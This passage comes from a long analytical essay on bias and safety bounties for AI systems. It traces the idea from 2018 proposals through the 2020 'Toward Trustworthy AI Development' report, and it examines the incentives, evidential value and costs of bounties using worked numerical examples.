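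Problems with a model's behaviour are also harder to fix than security bugs. When OpenAI opened a security bounty in 2023, it asked people to report these problems through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reprinted OpenAI's explanation that they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and take a lot of specialist research to investigate.

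### AI-written reports in 2025 and 2026

When Rubinovitz wrote the proposal, making a false report took some effort, but language models have since removed most of it. In May 2026 the database company Turso ended its bounty, complaining that a bad report took perhaps a minute to generate and hours to read and answer, according to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?*. Two months earlier, HackerOne had paused its Internet Bug Bounty, which began in 2013.

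The best figures come from curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, told Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that more than 15 per cent of reports had once turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the number of reports doubled and the share of real ones fell below 5 per cent. Reports also took longer to judge. When Stenberg asked a question, some reporters pasted it into a chatbot and sent back the answer. He ended curl's bug bounty at the end of January 2026.

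The quality of reports then recovered. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that almost every report now involved AI and that 15 to 16 per cent were real vulnerabilities, about the rate before the flood. But reports were arriving twice as fast as in 2025. Willison (2026) quoted a passage in which Stenberg wrote that by late May curl was receiving more than one report a day and he was working longer hours than ever.

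It is hard to tell how much of the recovery came from better models and how much from ending payments. Developers of Firefox, the Linux kernel and more than twenty other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, which suggests that better models were responsible. But Google was still paying for flaws in its open-source software when invalid automated reports led to its October pause. Paying for reports may well continue to attract people who submit them without checking.

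A chatbot can write a moving but false complaint of discrimination as easily as a false security report. Security programmes have responded to false reports by demanding proof. In April 2026, Google said that the most effective reports contained little beyond a "reproducer", a file or set of steps that triggers the flaw. The equivalent for bias would be a data set and the code that analyses it, which a customer with a frozen account can't supply. Kucenko and colleagues warn that stricter entry requirements could shut out people who cannot code but whose perspectives companies seldom hear. Demanding proof of this kind from people reporting bias would exclude many of the users Rubinovitz wanted to pay.

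An in-app form would partly solve the problem of false reports. If the form links each complaint to the complainant's account, the bank can automatically confirm that it froze the account and reject complaints from invented customers. It could then pay a small fixed sum for each genuine complaint, count the complaints by group, and keep larger rewards for people who submit a full analysis. Rubinovitz did not go into this much detail. The scheme would not work for systems such as chatbots, where anyone can open an account and provoke a bad answer.

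### Letting the company define bias

Rubinovitz assumed that each company would define bias according to "their company's values", as it wanted the market to perceive them. This is the weaker part of the post. The bank, which used a single threshold, could define bias as using different thresholds for different groups, and then reject a report of its unequal error rates without disputing the figures.

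A company can also exclude bias from its bounty altogether. OpenAI's 2023 security bounty did not cover biases in its language models, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. OpenAI's earlier feedback contest did accept complaints about harmful answers, but three OpenAI employees judged the entries and their decisions were final. Kucenko and colleagues describe a workshop on queer people's views of bias bounties, where one theme was that a company running its own bounty may have a conflict of interest. The organisers concluded that bounties cannot be effective unless the affected communities own them.

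There is still a reasonable case for starting with the company's definition. Specialists had not agreed on an alternative measure, and few companies would willingly pay for reports of whatever a stranger considered unfair. A precise definition also gives reporters a rule they can prove was broken, as in the data abuse bounties. If a company publishes a self-serving definition, critics can at least quote it and compare it with a competitor's.

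For this to work, the company has to publish its definition before reports come in, and people whose reports it rejects have to be free to go public. Rubinovitz asked for neither. The post presents the bounty as an alternative to complaining to the press in frustration, but bad press was the only penalty Rubinovitz thought companies faced, and it had got them to hire moderators. If a company paid for silence as well as the report, it would have less reason to fix the system than before.

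The case for letting the company define bias is also much weaker where bounties are compulsory, because a law that made the bank pay for reports of bias but let it decide what counted as bias would require almost nothing.

### Who proposed it first

About three months before Rubinovitz, Elazari Bar On had also proposed that ordinary users report bias. Cyware (2018), a security company, listed her Motherboard article on 4 May 2018, and Today's General Counsel's *A Call For Algorithm Bounty Hunters* (2018) summarised it on 15 May.

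Rubinovitz, who called the post "a first attempt at solving a hard problem," did not mention her in it and thanked only one person, Omar Bohsali, for his knowledge of security bounties. Rubinovitz may well have reached the idea independently, since anyone who compared biased software with insecure software in 2018 could have thought of it.

Some later accounts credit only Rubinovitz. When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it cited the post as "early published work on this topic" in a note on what inspired its contest, but left out Elazari Bar On. Kucenko and colleagues more accurately trace the idea to two articles from 2018. Rubinovitz may get more credit partly because "bias bounty" is the term that caught on. Rubinovitz was later one of the many co-authors of the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues.

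## The 2020 report: bounties as evidence for developers' claims

In April 2020 Miles Brundage of OpenAI and 58 co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which recommended that AI developers try paying outsiders for reports of bias and safety problems. Like Elazari Bar On and Rubinovitz, they wanted companies to find and fix bias, but they were mainly interested in how a company could give others good reason to believe its claims about its systems. A company's own word is weak evidence, but it becomes stronger if the company has offered outsiders money to prove it wrong and published what they found.

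### From principles to claims that others can check

By 2020 more than 80 organisations had published ethics principles for AI. Brundage and colleagues thought the principles useful because a developer that publishes them accepts a standard for judging its behaviour. But the principles are not binding, and people outside a company usually can't tell whether it follows them. Brundage and colleagues compared AI with air travel, where passengers trust aircraft makers because of the laws, institutions and engineering norms behind their safety publicity, rather than the publicity itself. Even those safeguards can fail, as recent crashes had shown.

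The project began with a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. The 35 participants came from universities, industry labs and civil society organisations, and 14 of them became authors. Neither Rubinovitz nor Elazari Bar On is listed as a participant. Rubinovitz probably joined later, when the organisers looked for authors with expertise the workshop had lacked. The workshop dealt with trust in AI generally, and the lead authors narrowed the subject to checkable claims while writing, partly in response to outside reviewers.

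The organisers admitted that important groups had been missing. Fewer than a third of the participants were women, and the organisers wanted more people of colour, people with disabilities and people from low-income communities. This is awkward for a proposal about bias, since the people most likely to suffer from it had little part in the early discussions. Companies had a larger part, with ten of the 59 authors listing OpenAI as an affiliation and five listing Google. Only the five lead authors vouched for the whole text, so the others didn't necessarily favour bounties.

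Brundage and colleagues call a claim verifiable if it is falsifiable and people can use evidence and arguments to assess how likely it is to be true. This is a weaker standard than formal verification in computer science, which requires a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Brundage and colleagues expected few claims about AI to meet that stricter standard. Some of the claims they list are specific, such as that a system's decisions show statistical parity, which usually means that it gives a favourable decision to the same share of people in each group. Others, such as a developer's promise to act in line with society's interests, are too vague to test.

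If the invented bank announces that its fraud software treats all customers fairly, nobody can refute this, because the bank can choose what "fairly" means after seeing the evidence. A promise to keep the two groups' error rates within one percentage point of each other could be checked against the bank's own figures, which show a larger gap.

The more precise claim also covers less. The bank could keep its promise about frozen accounts and still discriminate when it grants mortgages. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that narrow properties are easier to verify, but that the public usually cares about the general ones.

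The report also uses a method called Claims, Arguments and Evidence, which engineers use to argue that a nuclear plant or an aircraft is safe. The engineer states a claim, collects evidence and sets out the argument that links the two. In the bank's case, the claim would be the promise about error rates, and the evidence would be the record of a bounty that had produced no valid reports. The argument would be that somebody would have reported a larger gap if there had been one. The argument is the doubtful part because it depends on how many people looked and how well they could examine the system.

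### Bounties beside audits, red teams and incident reports

Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations. Three concern hardware, such as chips that keep data secure, and three concern software, such as tools for interpreting what a model does. Bounties are one of the four that concern institutions, along with third-party auditing, red teaming and sharing information about AI incidents.

A third-party auditor would see the bank's private records in confidence, calculate the error rates and report whether the bank's claim is true. A red team, usually the bank's own staff or people it hires, would act as an adversary, perhaps by trying to get an honest customer's account frozen. With incident sharing, the bank would describe the frozen accounts to other banks after something had gone wrong, so that they could check their own software. In a bounty, the bank would invite strangers to look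 for problems without giving them its records.

An audit is a better way to check the claim about error rates. An auditor with the records could do it in days, whereas a stranger would have to find customers in both groups and persuade them to share their histories. A bounty makes more sense when the developer does not know what to look for. The carmaker's engineers tested the pedestrian detector on dry streets because they had not thought about snow. An auditor who checked only the engineers' claims might miss the problem too, but a driver in northern Norway would notice it.

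The recommendations also vary in strength. Brundage and colleagues said that developers "should run" red team exercises and share more information about incidents. For auditing, they asked only for a task force to study how to conduct and fund it. They asked developers to "pilot" bounties, which suggests that they thought the idea was promising but did not know whether it would work.

### How a bounty would test a claim

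Section 2.3, on bounties, starts from the problem that people outside an AI developer have too little incentive to look for bias and safety problems, and no formal process for reporting what they find. As a result, few outsiders look. A bounty would provide a reward and a place to send reports. More people would then examine each system, making it more likely that someone confirms or refutes the developer's claims about it.

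The report illustrates the problem with two real cases. One is the racial bias that Ziad Obermeyer and others found in a health-care algorithm. The algorithm used the cost of patients' care to estimate how much care they needed, although less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Obermeyer's team found the bias using a hospital's patient records, which included the algorithm's scores. A bounty hunter would not normally have such records, and a hospital could not lawfully give them to anybody who asked. The case is therefore good evidence that AI systems need more scrutiny, but weaker evidence that a bounty would provide it.

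For the other case, Brundage and colleagues cite a newspaper story from November 2019 about the Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs. Customers had complained on social media that the card gave women lower credit limits than men. One, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson, wrote that his limit was twenty times his wife's. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated and reported in March 2021 that it found no unlawful discrimination.

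Brundage and colleagues suggested that users might take such complaints straight to the company if it were more open about possible faults and paid for reports. With a bounty, Goldman Sachs could have checked the complaints against its own records without waiting for a scandal. But if it had announced that it had found no discrimination, customers would have had little reason to believe it. They had better reason to believe a regulator that had examined the bank's data. A private report to a company gives outsiders evidence only if somebody they trust publishes the outcome.

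The authors did not want bounties to replace public complaint. They noted that bounties do not solve every problem and that going public is sometimes appropriate. Rubinovitz had not asked for this safeguard.

The report also suggested combining bounties with model cards, which are short documents describing how well a model performs, for whom, and under what conditions it fails. A developer could offer a public reward to anyone who found problematic behaviour that the card did not list. This is probably the most useful idea in the section, because it gives developers a rule for sorting submissions. If the carmaker's card said that the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100 on dry streets and 3 in 100 in rain, a driver who showed that it misses 20 in 100 in snow would have found something new. If the card already listed the figure for snow, the driver's submission would be a duplicate.

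Bounties work less well for harms that nobody has learned to measure. Brundage and colleagues wanted better safety metrics to make bounties comparable, but they also wanted developers to accept reports of problems that existing metrics do not capture. A triager can check a report against a metric if one exists. Otherwise she has to use her own judgement, which may not be independent because the developer employs her.

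### What a pilot would have to settle

Brundage and colleagues listed six issues that a developer would have to address, and credited Rubinovitz's 2018 post for them. The list omits legal protection for testers. Elazari Bar On's work dealt with that issue at length, but they did not cite it. They described security bounties as a legal way to report flaws, but did not discuss how an AI developer would make its own bounty legal for testers who need to use fake accounts or scraping.

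A developer would first have to decide how much to pay for problems of different scale and severity. Security programmes can start from a standard scoring formula, but nobody had an equivalent for bias. The developer would also need a process for inviting and judging reports, and a suitable way for users to report problems in a product, such as Rubinovitz's in-app form.

Another issue is timely disclosure. Security researchers have coordinated disclosure, though they disagree about the details, and the AI community had no comparable norms in 2020. Brundage and colleagues warned that the reports a company receives through a publicly advertised bounty may stay private. Without explicit rules for handling those reports promptly and legitimately, they wrote, a bounty would "provide little assurance".

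A developer would also have to decide how to handle confirmed problems and release fixes. A security fix usually changes some lines of code. To fix its detector, the carmaker might need a winter's worth of new footage and months of retraining, and the retrained detector might do worse in rain.

Brundage and colleagues therefore suggested that a developer might sometimes pay for information even when it has no fix ready. They argued that accurate documentation is valuable to users, and that developers often do not claim their systems are fully robust. For example, a driver who knows that a pedestrian detector misses one person in five in snow can switch it off when it snows. The suggestion fits the rest of their argument, because a bounty that leads to a more accurate model card makes the developer's claims more reliable even if the model does not improve.

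Because updating a document is much cheaper than retraining a model, a developer could be tempted to pay for a report, add a line to the model card and carry on selling the product. That may be acceptable for a research model whose users read the documentation, but it would not protect pedestrians, who have not read the card and did not choose the car. Brundage and colleagues wrote that developers need to respond more carefully when a model is already in wide use.

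The last issue on the list is how to avoid perverse incentives.

### Katie Moussouris's warning

The report cites Katie Moussouris on perverse incentives. She created Microsoft's bug bounty programme and helped create the Pentagon's. At a 2018 conference in Krakow, she warned companies against relying on bounties, according to Computer Weekly's *Bug bounties not a silver bullet, Katie Moussouris warns*.

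Moussouris's main concern was that large rewards would draw skilled people away from staff jobs. Some companies were offering $250,000 for rare and serious flaws. Few people can find such flaws, and companies need those people on staff, where they can prevent mistakes while a product is still being designed. A large bounty gives them a reason to stay outside and wait for the product to ship. Moussouris said hiring managers also feared losing existing staff, since a former employee might have to wait only six months before claiming a reward. She cited Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in processor design that became public in 2018, and wanted chip companies to prevent the next such flaw themselves, because a report comes too late once millions of chips have shipped.

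She also cited Uber as a company whose payment rewarded the wrong behaviour. Its bounty limit was $10,000, but it paid a hacker who had taken 57 million records $100,000 to delete the data and keep quiet. According to Moussouris, other hackers learned from this that they could negotiate a higher price by taking millions of records instead of the single one needed to prove a flaw.

Brundage and colleagues adapted the warning slightly. They worried that poorly specified bounties would draw people into the wrong work and so harm talent pipelines, whereas Moussouris had worried mostly about price. Price has not been a problem for bias bounties. Kucenko and colleagues found that organisers' published prize pools ranged from $7,000 to $24,000 for a whole contest, which is unlikely to draw anyone away from a job at an AI company. Poor specification is a more realistic problem. If a developer pays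 for every offensive sentence that someone gets from a chatbot, people will spend their time collecting offensive sentences, and few will do the slower work of comparing how the chatbot treats different groups.

Two of Moussouris's other points are more relevant to using bounties as evidence. She said that most bounties find easy flaws that commercial or even free tools could have caught, and that running one had become "virtue signalling", a way for a company to look serious about security. If both are true, a company can have a busy bounty, a good reputation and serious flaws that nobody has looked for.

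Moussouris later told Computer Weekly, in *Why bug bounty schemes have not led to secure software*, that many companies make researchers sign non-disclosure agreements before paying them, and that some then leave the flaws unfixed. She often sees "a big pile of unfixed bugs", including at well-funded public companies. Outsiders see only that the bounty exists and that no alarming reports have come out of it.

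### What silence from a bounty proves

A valid report can refute a precise claim at once, but it is harder to know what to conclude when a bounty draws no reports. Brundage and colleagues wrote that the community of bounty hunters might be too small to give strong assurance. They did not put numbers on this, so the numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 AI systems have a certain flaw, and each person who searches a flawed system has a 2 per cent chance of finding it, independently of the others. If 100 people search each system, the chance that they all miss the flaw is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 per cent. About 66 of the flawed systems would therefore draw no reports, and neither would the 500 sound ones. Among these 566 systems, about 12 per cent have the flaw, compared with 50 per cent of all the systems before the search.

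If only 5 people search each system, they miss the flaw about 90 per cent of the time. Then 452 flawed systems pass without a report, along with the 500 sound ones, so a system with no reports still has about a 47 per cent chance of being flawed. The lack of reports is therefore almost no evidence that a system is sound.

| People who search | Chance that all of them miss an existing flaw | Chance of a flaw after no reports |
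|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 47% |
| 20 | 67% | 40% |
| 50 | 36% | 27% |
| 100 | 13% | 12% |
| 200 | 2% | 2% |

Both developers can truthfully announce that they ran a bounty and received no valid reports, so outsiders can't draw a conclusion from either announcement unless the developer also publishes how many people searched.

The strength of this evidence depends on each searcher's chance of finding the flaw as well as on the number of searchers. A flaw like the one in the health-care algorithm is very hard to find without patient records. If each searcher has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it, 100 searchers will all miss it about 90 per cent of the time. Their finding nothing is then no stronger evidence than 5 people finding nothing when each has a 2 per cent chance of finding the easier flaw. The developer should therefore also publish what access the searchers had and what they tested.

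The calculation also assumes that people search independently. If all 100 ran the same test, they would all succeed or all fail, and the chance of a flaw after a bounty that found nothing would be 49.5 per cent, the same as after a single search. This matters more now that many bounty hunters use AI tools. Moussouris pointed to XBow, an automated testing system that topped a bug bounty leaderboard by working systematically through flaws that are relatively easy to find. If a hundred people prompt the same language model in similar ways, their searches may provide only as much evidence as those of a few independent searchers.

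Finally, the developer has to publish the reports it receives. Suppose that 100 people search, as in the first case, but developers keep half of the discoveries secret. Searchers find the flaw in 434 systems, and the public hears about 217 of them. Of the 783 systems with no published report, 283 have the flaw, so the chance that such a system is flawed is 36 per cent rather than 12 per cent. If developers kept every discovery secret, the chance would stay at 50 per cent however many people searched. A non-disclosure agreement can therefore remove much of a bounty's value as evidence, even if the developer fixes the flaws it learns about.

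Developers rarely know how many people searched, because they count only reports. Someone who spends a weekend testing the bank's software and finds nothing wrong has no reason to write in, since a bounty pays only for problems. A developer could ask participants to register and log their tests, and could pay a small fixed fee for a well-documented search that found nothing. Such a programme would start to resemble an audit by a large crowd and would cost more than an ordinary bounty.

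Running a bounty is a convincing sign of good faith only if a developer with something to hide would be afraid to run one. A developer that suspects its system is biased would avoid a well-advertised bounty with 200 skilled participants and full publication of the findings. But it would have little to fear from a bounty that only five people notice and that requires a non-disclosure agreement, and it could still mention that bounty in its publicity.

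Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that verifiable claims might not make developers behave well. They noted that consumers may never demand the evidence, and that people harmed by a system often lack the power to force a change even after someone proves a claim false. They concluded that governments would have to regulate, partly to make developers provide evidence for important claims.

### Press coverage and official endorsements

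Bounties were one of the report's ten recommendations, but much of the press coverage led with them. VentureBeat's *AI researchers propose bias bounties to put ethics principles into practice*, published the same week as the report, described the scheme as paying developers to find bias, although the report proposed paying people outside the developer. The article credited the idea to Rubinovitz. Section 2.3 of the report cites no other source for it, which probably helps to explain why later accounts omit Elazari Bar On.

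Other outlets followed within two weeks. Earley (2020), in *Experts suggest ‘bias bounties’ could improve AI ethics*, repeated the authors' caution that bounties cannot ensure that a system is safe, secure or fair. The Financial Times also covered the proposal and, according to a summary by the International Institute of Communications, *‘Bias bounty’ suggested to combat AI discrimination* (2020), expected the bounty hunters to include journalists and members of the public as well as researchers. Global Government Forum's *AI experts call for ‘bias bounties’ to boost ethics scrutiny* (2020) covered it for civil servants.

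The UK government took up the idea the following year in its *Ethics, Transparency and Accountability Framework for Automated Decision-Making* (2021), published on 13 May. The framework guides departments that use algorithms to make decisions or help officials make them. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government publishes framework on automated decision-making*, the Cabinet Office, the Central Digital and Data Office and the Office for Artificial Intelligence wrote it. Its section on fair services tells departments to run "bias and safety bounties" that give hackers an incentive to find "discriminatory elements", and it lists the 2020 report as a resource. In *Bias Bounties* (2021), an adviser at Jisc, the British universities' technology agency, wrote that so many AI ethics frameworks were appearing that only new ideas were worth noticing. The adviser counted deliberately looking for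 ways a system could go wrong among them.

The guidance endorses bounties only weakly. Departments are legally required to carry out an equality impact assessment, but they don't have to run a bounty. The guidance does not suggest a reward, a judge or a rule for publishing results, so it leaves most of the six issues open. It also names only discrimination as the target and leaves out safety. It gives the job of running the bounty to the department that uses a system instead of the company that develops it, and a department that rents its software may not have the right to let outsiders test it.

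In another part of the framework, the UK government told departments to publish by default any algorithm that enables automated decisions. This would help bounty hunters, because outsiders cannot test a system they have never heard of.

Neither this framework nor NIST's recommendation had much visible effect in the first few years. When Kucenko and colleagues searched in November 2024, they found five bias bounty programmes, all time-limited contests run by American organisations. They searched only in English, but that should not have hidden a British programme. The US Department of Defense was the only government body among the organisers.

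In December 2021, twelve researchers, including the 2020 report's five lead authors, summarised and updated its recommendations in *Science*. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) dropped the three recommendations on hardware and kept bounties. By then the researchers could point to Twitter's contest of July 2021 and the AJL's research on bounties for algorithmic harms. They also made the evidential purpose of bounties clearer, grouping them with auditing and incident sharing as ways to get outsiders to evaluate developers and pass the results on to users.

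The report gave software security as a precedent. Companies and independent researchers had begun as antagonists, it said, and bounties had helped align their interests and increase trust in companies that took part seriously. Academics and journalists who investigate AI were still at the antagonistic stage, with limited access to the systems they studied.

In a University of Cambridge press release, lead author Shahar Avin said the public needed to be able to tell apart "the trustworthy, the snake-oil salesmen, and the clueless". He argued that until they could, developers would be under pressure to cut corners because they would gain nothing by being careful. The university also listed bias bounties among the ways companies could prove their integrity before releasing AI to the public, although the *Science* article proposes rewards for people who study systems already on the market. Avin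 and colleagues added that bounties do not shift the burden away from developers, who should also spend more on finding problems before release.

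## Why proponents expected security incentives to work on other harms

The proposals of 2018 to 2020 all cited the success of security bounties, but none explained at length why bounties should also work for bias. Brundage and colleagues conceded that the analogy between security vulnerabilities and the limitations of AI systems is not perfect. The expectation rests on five assumptions: that more searchers find more problems, that payment attracts searchers, that people will choose to report privately for payment over the alternatives, that flaws cost companies enough to make reports worth buying, and that companies can fix what people report.

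### More searchers find more problems

Elazari Bar On openly assumed that crowds could find bias as they find software bugs when she applied Linus's law to bias. The programmer Eric Raymond coined the law, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and named it after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. It means that a flaw that baffles one person will be obvious to somebody in a large enough crowd.

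Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, tested the idea on 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne. They found that the number of rewarded bugs grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many bugs. Each researcher found only a limited number in any one programme. Maillart and colleagues explained this with an older theory of software testing, in which each person finds the bugs that their particular skills and habits allow and then stops finding new ones. They therefore advised companies to put more effort into recruiting new people than into keeping those who had already done well.

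This is good evidence that crowds help, but it does not show that all bugs are shallow, since nobody knows how many remained. The rate of discovery also fell roughly with the 0.4 power of a programme's age, so a programme with ten finds in its first week would have about four in its tenth and two in its fifty-second. The link between researchers and bugs may run partly the other way, because a famous company with a sprawling website has many bugs and attracts many researchers. The data also came from rewards, so they probably left out people who searched and found nothing.

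Finding bias depends a lot on whether one person can see the problem alone. The shopper found a vulnerability alone by changing a digit in a web address. But at the invented bank, with its error rates of 2 and 8 per cent, a researcher would need the histories of about 200 honest customers from each group to have a four in five chance of showing the gap at the conventional level of statistical significance.

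Suppose ten people look for the bias, and each recruits 20 customers from each group. On average, each would find 0.4 wrongly frozen accounts in group A and 1.6 in group B, too few to show a difference between the groups. Their combined data would cover 200 customers from each group, which would be enough. But a bounty that pays only for the first valid report gives them a reason not to share their data, so all ten might fail to show the bias.

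Linus's law works better where outsiders can run the system, as Twitter allowed in its 2021 contest. If a carmaker published its pedestrian detector, a thousand drivers could test it on footage from different places, and some of that footage would surely show snow. Companies seldom give that much access. QueerInAI (2023), a group of queer researchers in AI, objected that companies running bias bounties let the public interact with a system but provide no way to examine its data or internals. Participants can then collect bad outputs but can rarely trace them to a design decision.

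### Pay attracts searchers

Rubinovitz wanted to pay people for the work of reporting bias, and Brundage and colleagues attributed the lack of scrutiny partly to too little incentive. Economists measure how supply responds to price as an elasticity, the percentage by which supply rises when the price rises by 1 per cent.

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, used more than 3,800 monthly records of HackerOne programmes from August 2014 to January 2020 to estimate how strongly rewards affect the number of valid reports. They found an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2 for a typical programme. Such a programme received four valid reports a month, so doubling its rewards would add about half a report a month at best. They concluded that hackers work largely for other reasons, such as experience, reputation or altruism, and that companies with little money can therefore still benefit from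 bounties. Ng worked for HackerOne, which had an interest in that conclusion. Sridhar and Ng acknowledged that their estimate was probably too low because they could not control for the severity of the flaws.

Google provided a cleaner test in July 2024, when it roughly tripled the top reward in its main bounty, from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. Flaws that Google rated high-severity or critical rose from about 10 a month to 15. But the average payment for them more than tripled, so the elasticity was only 0.24, not far above Sridhar and Ng's figure.

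The response to higher payments was much stronger for the best work. Bugs with reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 a month to 4.7, while the average payment for them rose about two and a half times. That gives an elasticity of 1.34. The estimate is uncertain because there were so few reports, and the plausible range is 0.36 to 5.4. The response seemed even stronger for reports about systems where a flaw would have global impact.

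After Google raised its rewards, about as many people as before sent it their first report each month, but a few of the newcomers were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that most bug hunters come across flaws while using a product, or search as a hobby, and need only enough money to make a flaw worth writing up, while a minority hunt bugs for a living and go where the pay is best.

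If this is also true of bias, a small payment should be enough to bring in complaints from customers with frozen accounts, and raising it would achieve little. Audits would need larger rewards. Paying 400 bank customers $10 each for their history would cost the researcher $4,000, before counting her own time. The $100 to $1,000 that Rubinovitz quoted as the usual price on HackerOne would not cover her costs. There have been too few bias bounties to estimate how strongly submissions respond to the size of the reward, but low rewards would probably produce many anecdotes and few studies.

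Nicolas Kayser-Bril made a similar argument about pay after the 2021 contest, in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*. He was head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which studies automated decision-making. He wrote that Twitter had offered $7,000 in total, about two weeks' wages for a software engineer, and that some 25 entrants had received nothing, while the average payout for a security bug was more than $10,000. He thought bias bounties were very unlikely to match the success of security bounties unless hunters could live off their findings.

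Kayser-Bril's $10,000 figure looks far too high. Sridhar and Ng give a median of $800 per bounty, and Facebook's average in 2017 was almost $1,900. Kayser-Bril may have been thinking of payments per person rather than per bounty. Google paid $6.7 million to 662 researchers in 2020, or about $10,100 each, according to ZDNet's *The new weapon in the fight against biased algorithms*, which he cited for another point. Twitter's five winners received $1,400 on average, which compares well with an ordinary security reward.

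His claim about making a living was better supported. In a HackerOne survey of nearly 1,700 hackers, reported in Dark Reading's *You Break It, They Buy It*, about 14 per cent relied on bounties for at least 90 per cent of their income, and another 25 per cent for at least half. Most hackers therefore don't live off bounties, but Sridhar and Ng cite a finding that the top 7 per cent account for nearly 40 per cent of valid reports.

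Security bug hunters can earn a living because they have hundreds of companies to choose from. Maillart and colleagues found that the expected payoff from staying with one programme falls with each bug a researcher finds there, because the difficulty of finding the next bug rises faster than the reward. Researchers can avoid this by moving between programmes. When Twitter's contest closed, a bias hunter who had spent a week learning to test its software had almost nowhere else to use that skill.

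Bounty work is precarious even in security. For *Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens interviewed hackers and described their work as piecework, paid by the bug on terms that vary greatly between companies, without the job security of regular staff. Reputation is not a reliable substitute for money either. Akgul and colleagues (2023) surveyed 159 bug hunters and found that rewards and opportunities to learn were the most important benefits, while earning a reputation was one of the least important motives. This can be reconciled with Sridhar and Ng, since people can insist on being paid without caring much whether the sum is $500 or $1,000. It is a bigger problem for Elazari Bar On, who had counted on reputation as well as money to attract auditors.

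Companies can also spend the money on tools instead of larger bounties. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes research with economists and policy specialists from MIT and Harvard, who concluded that price alone does not control the market for unknown vulnerabilities. They thought that offering rewards for tools that find flaws was a more efficient way to reduce attackers' stock of these vulnerabilities. For bias, a tool that let bank customers safely pool their account histories could well achieve more than a larger prize.

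### People choose a paid private report over the alternatives

Brundage and colleagues suggested that users might take their complaints to a company instead of the public if the company paid for them. They noted in a footnote, as some evidence for this, that companies had paid many millions of dollars for security reports.

The payments show that companies were willing to buy vulnerability reports and hackers were willing to sell them. But the total is weak evidence because it counts only the people who chose to report, not those who published their findings, sold them to someone else or did nothing. A survey that Sridhar and Ng cite is more informative. Nearly a quarter of the 1,698 HackerOne researchers who took part had kept a vulnerability to themselves because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared a lawsuit. A safe private channel would probably have brought in some of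 those reports, and it might do the same for algorithm auditors, who face similar legal threats.

Security researchers also differ in that they can sell a flaw to attackers instead of reporting it. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) cites Luca Allodi's finding that underground markets priced exploits, the tools that take advantage of a flaw, as high as legitimate bounties or higher. According to Hackett (2018), in *Cyber Saturday*, research by Katie Moussouris suggested that companies can never match what black-market brokers pay for severe flaws. Mårten Mickos, then HackerOne's chief executive, replied that a few flaws can fetch a million dollars or more but that the vast majority are trivial and fetch far less.

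Sridhar and Ng estimated that financial companies received 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries, a large gap when the typical programme received four. Some researchers may be selling flaws to criminals instead of reporting them. Criminals can easily make money from stolen bank accounts, so the gap fits a theory of Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, that hackers consider what a flaw would earn them elsewhere. But the estimate is statistically uncertain, and banks may be harder to break into.

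Thieves have no reason to buy a bias finding, because they cannot use the news that a bank freezes too many accounts in group B. Companies might welcome not having to outbid anyone, but it also means that nothing pushes the price up and no attacker is racing to use the flaw before the company fixes it.

The main alternative to a bias bounty is to publicize the problem without being paid, which can work well. The 2018 audit *Gender Shades* found that facial-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ was least accurate at identifying the gender of darker-skinned women. All three companies released updates within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and found that the three companies' error rates for this group had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, still had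 error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group. This was not a controlled experiment, and the companies may have differed in other ways. Even so, the auditors got large improvements without being paid by any company.

Publicity helps some people more than others. David Heinemeier Hansson, whose complaint about the Apple Card led to a state investigation, already had an audience as a well-known software developer. An ordinary customer who posts the same complaint may get only a few sympathetic replies, so she has more to gain from reporting it for a payment. Academics and journalists need to publish to do their jobs, and a reward of a few hundred dollars is poor compensation for staying silent. They would be more likely to take part in a bounty if the rules let them publish after a fixed period, whether or not the company had acted.

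### Flaws cost companies money

A company that cared only about profit would buy a report if it satisfied a simple inequality:

expected loss avoided > reward + cost of triage

The expected loss a company avoids by acting on a report is the size of the possible loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability.

Help Net Security's *Organizations award hackers up to $900,000 a year in bug bounties* gives $4 million as the average loss from a data breach in about 2017. If the flaw that let strangers read the online shop's invoices had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a breach of that size, and repairing it removed the risk, the shop would avoid an expected loss of $40,000. With a reward of $2,000, and about $1,500 for sorting through the reports that earn nothing, as it might have been at Meta in 2021, the shop would spend about $3,500. Paying for the report would still make sense if the chance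 of a breach were 1 in 1,000, because the expected loss avoided would be $4,000.

The bank wrongly freezes 80 accounts in group B, 60 more than it would if both groups had the same 2 per cent error rate. If a quarter of those 60 customers leave, and each had been worth $300 in profit, the bank loses $4,500. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a regulator will discover the gap and fine the bank $1 million, the expected loss rises by $1,000. The report costs $9,500, a $500 reward plus $9,000 for triage, on the guess that each bias report takes three hours to check. The bank would therefore lose $4,000 by buying the report.

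| Case | Expected loss avoided | Reward and triage | Net gain to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop with a flaw that exposes invoices | $40,000 | $3,500 | $36,500 |
| Bank, 1 in 1,000 chance of a fine | $5,500 | $9,500 | –$4,000 |
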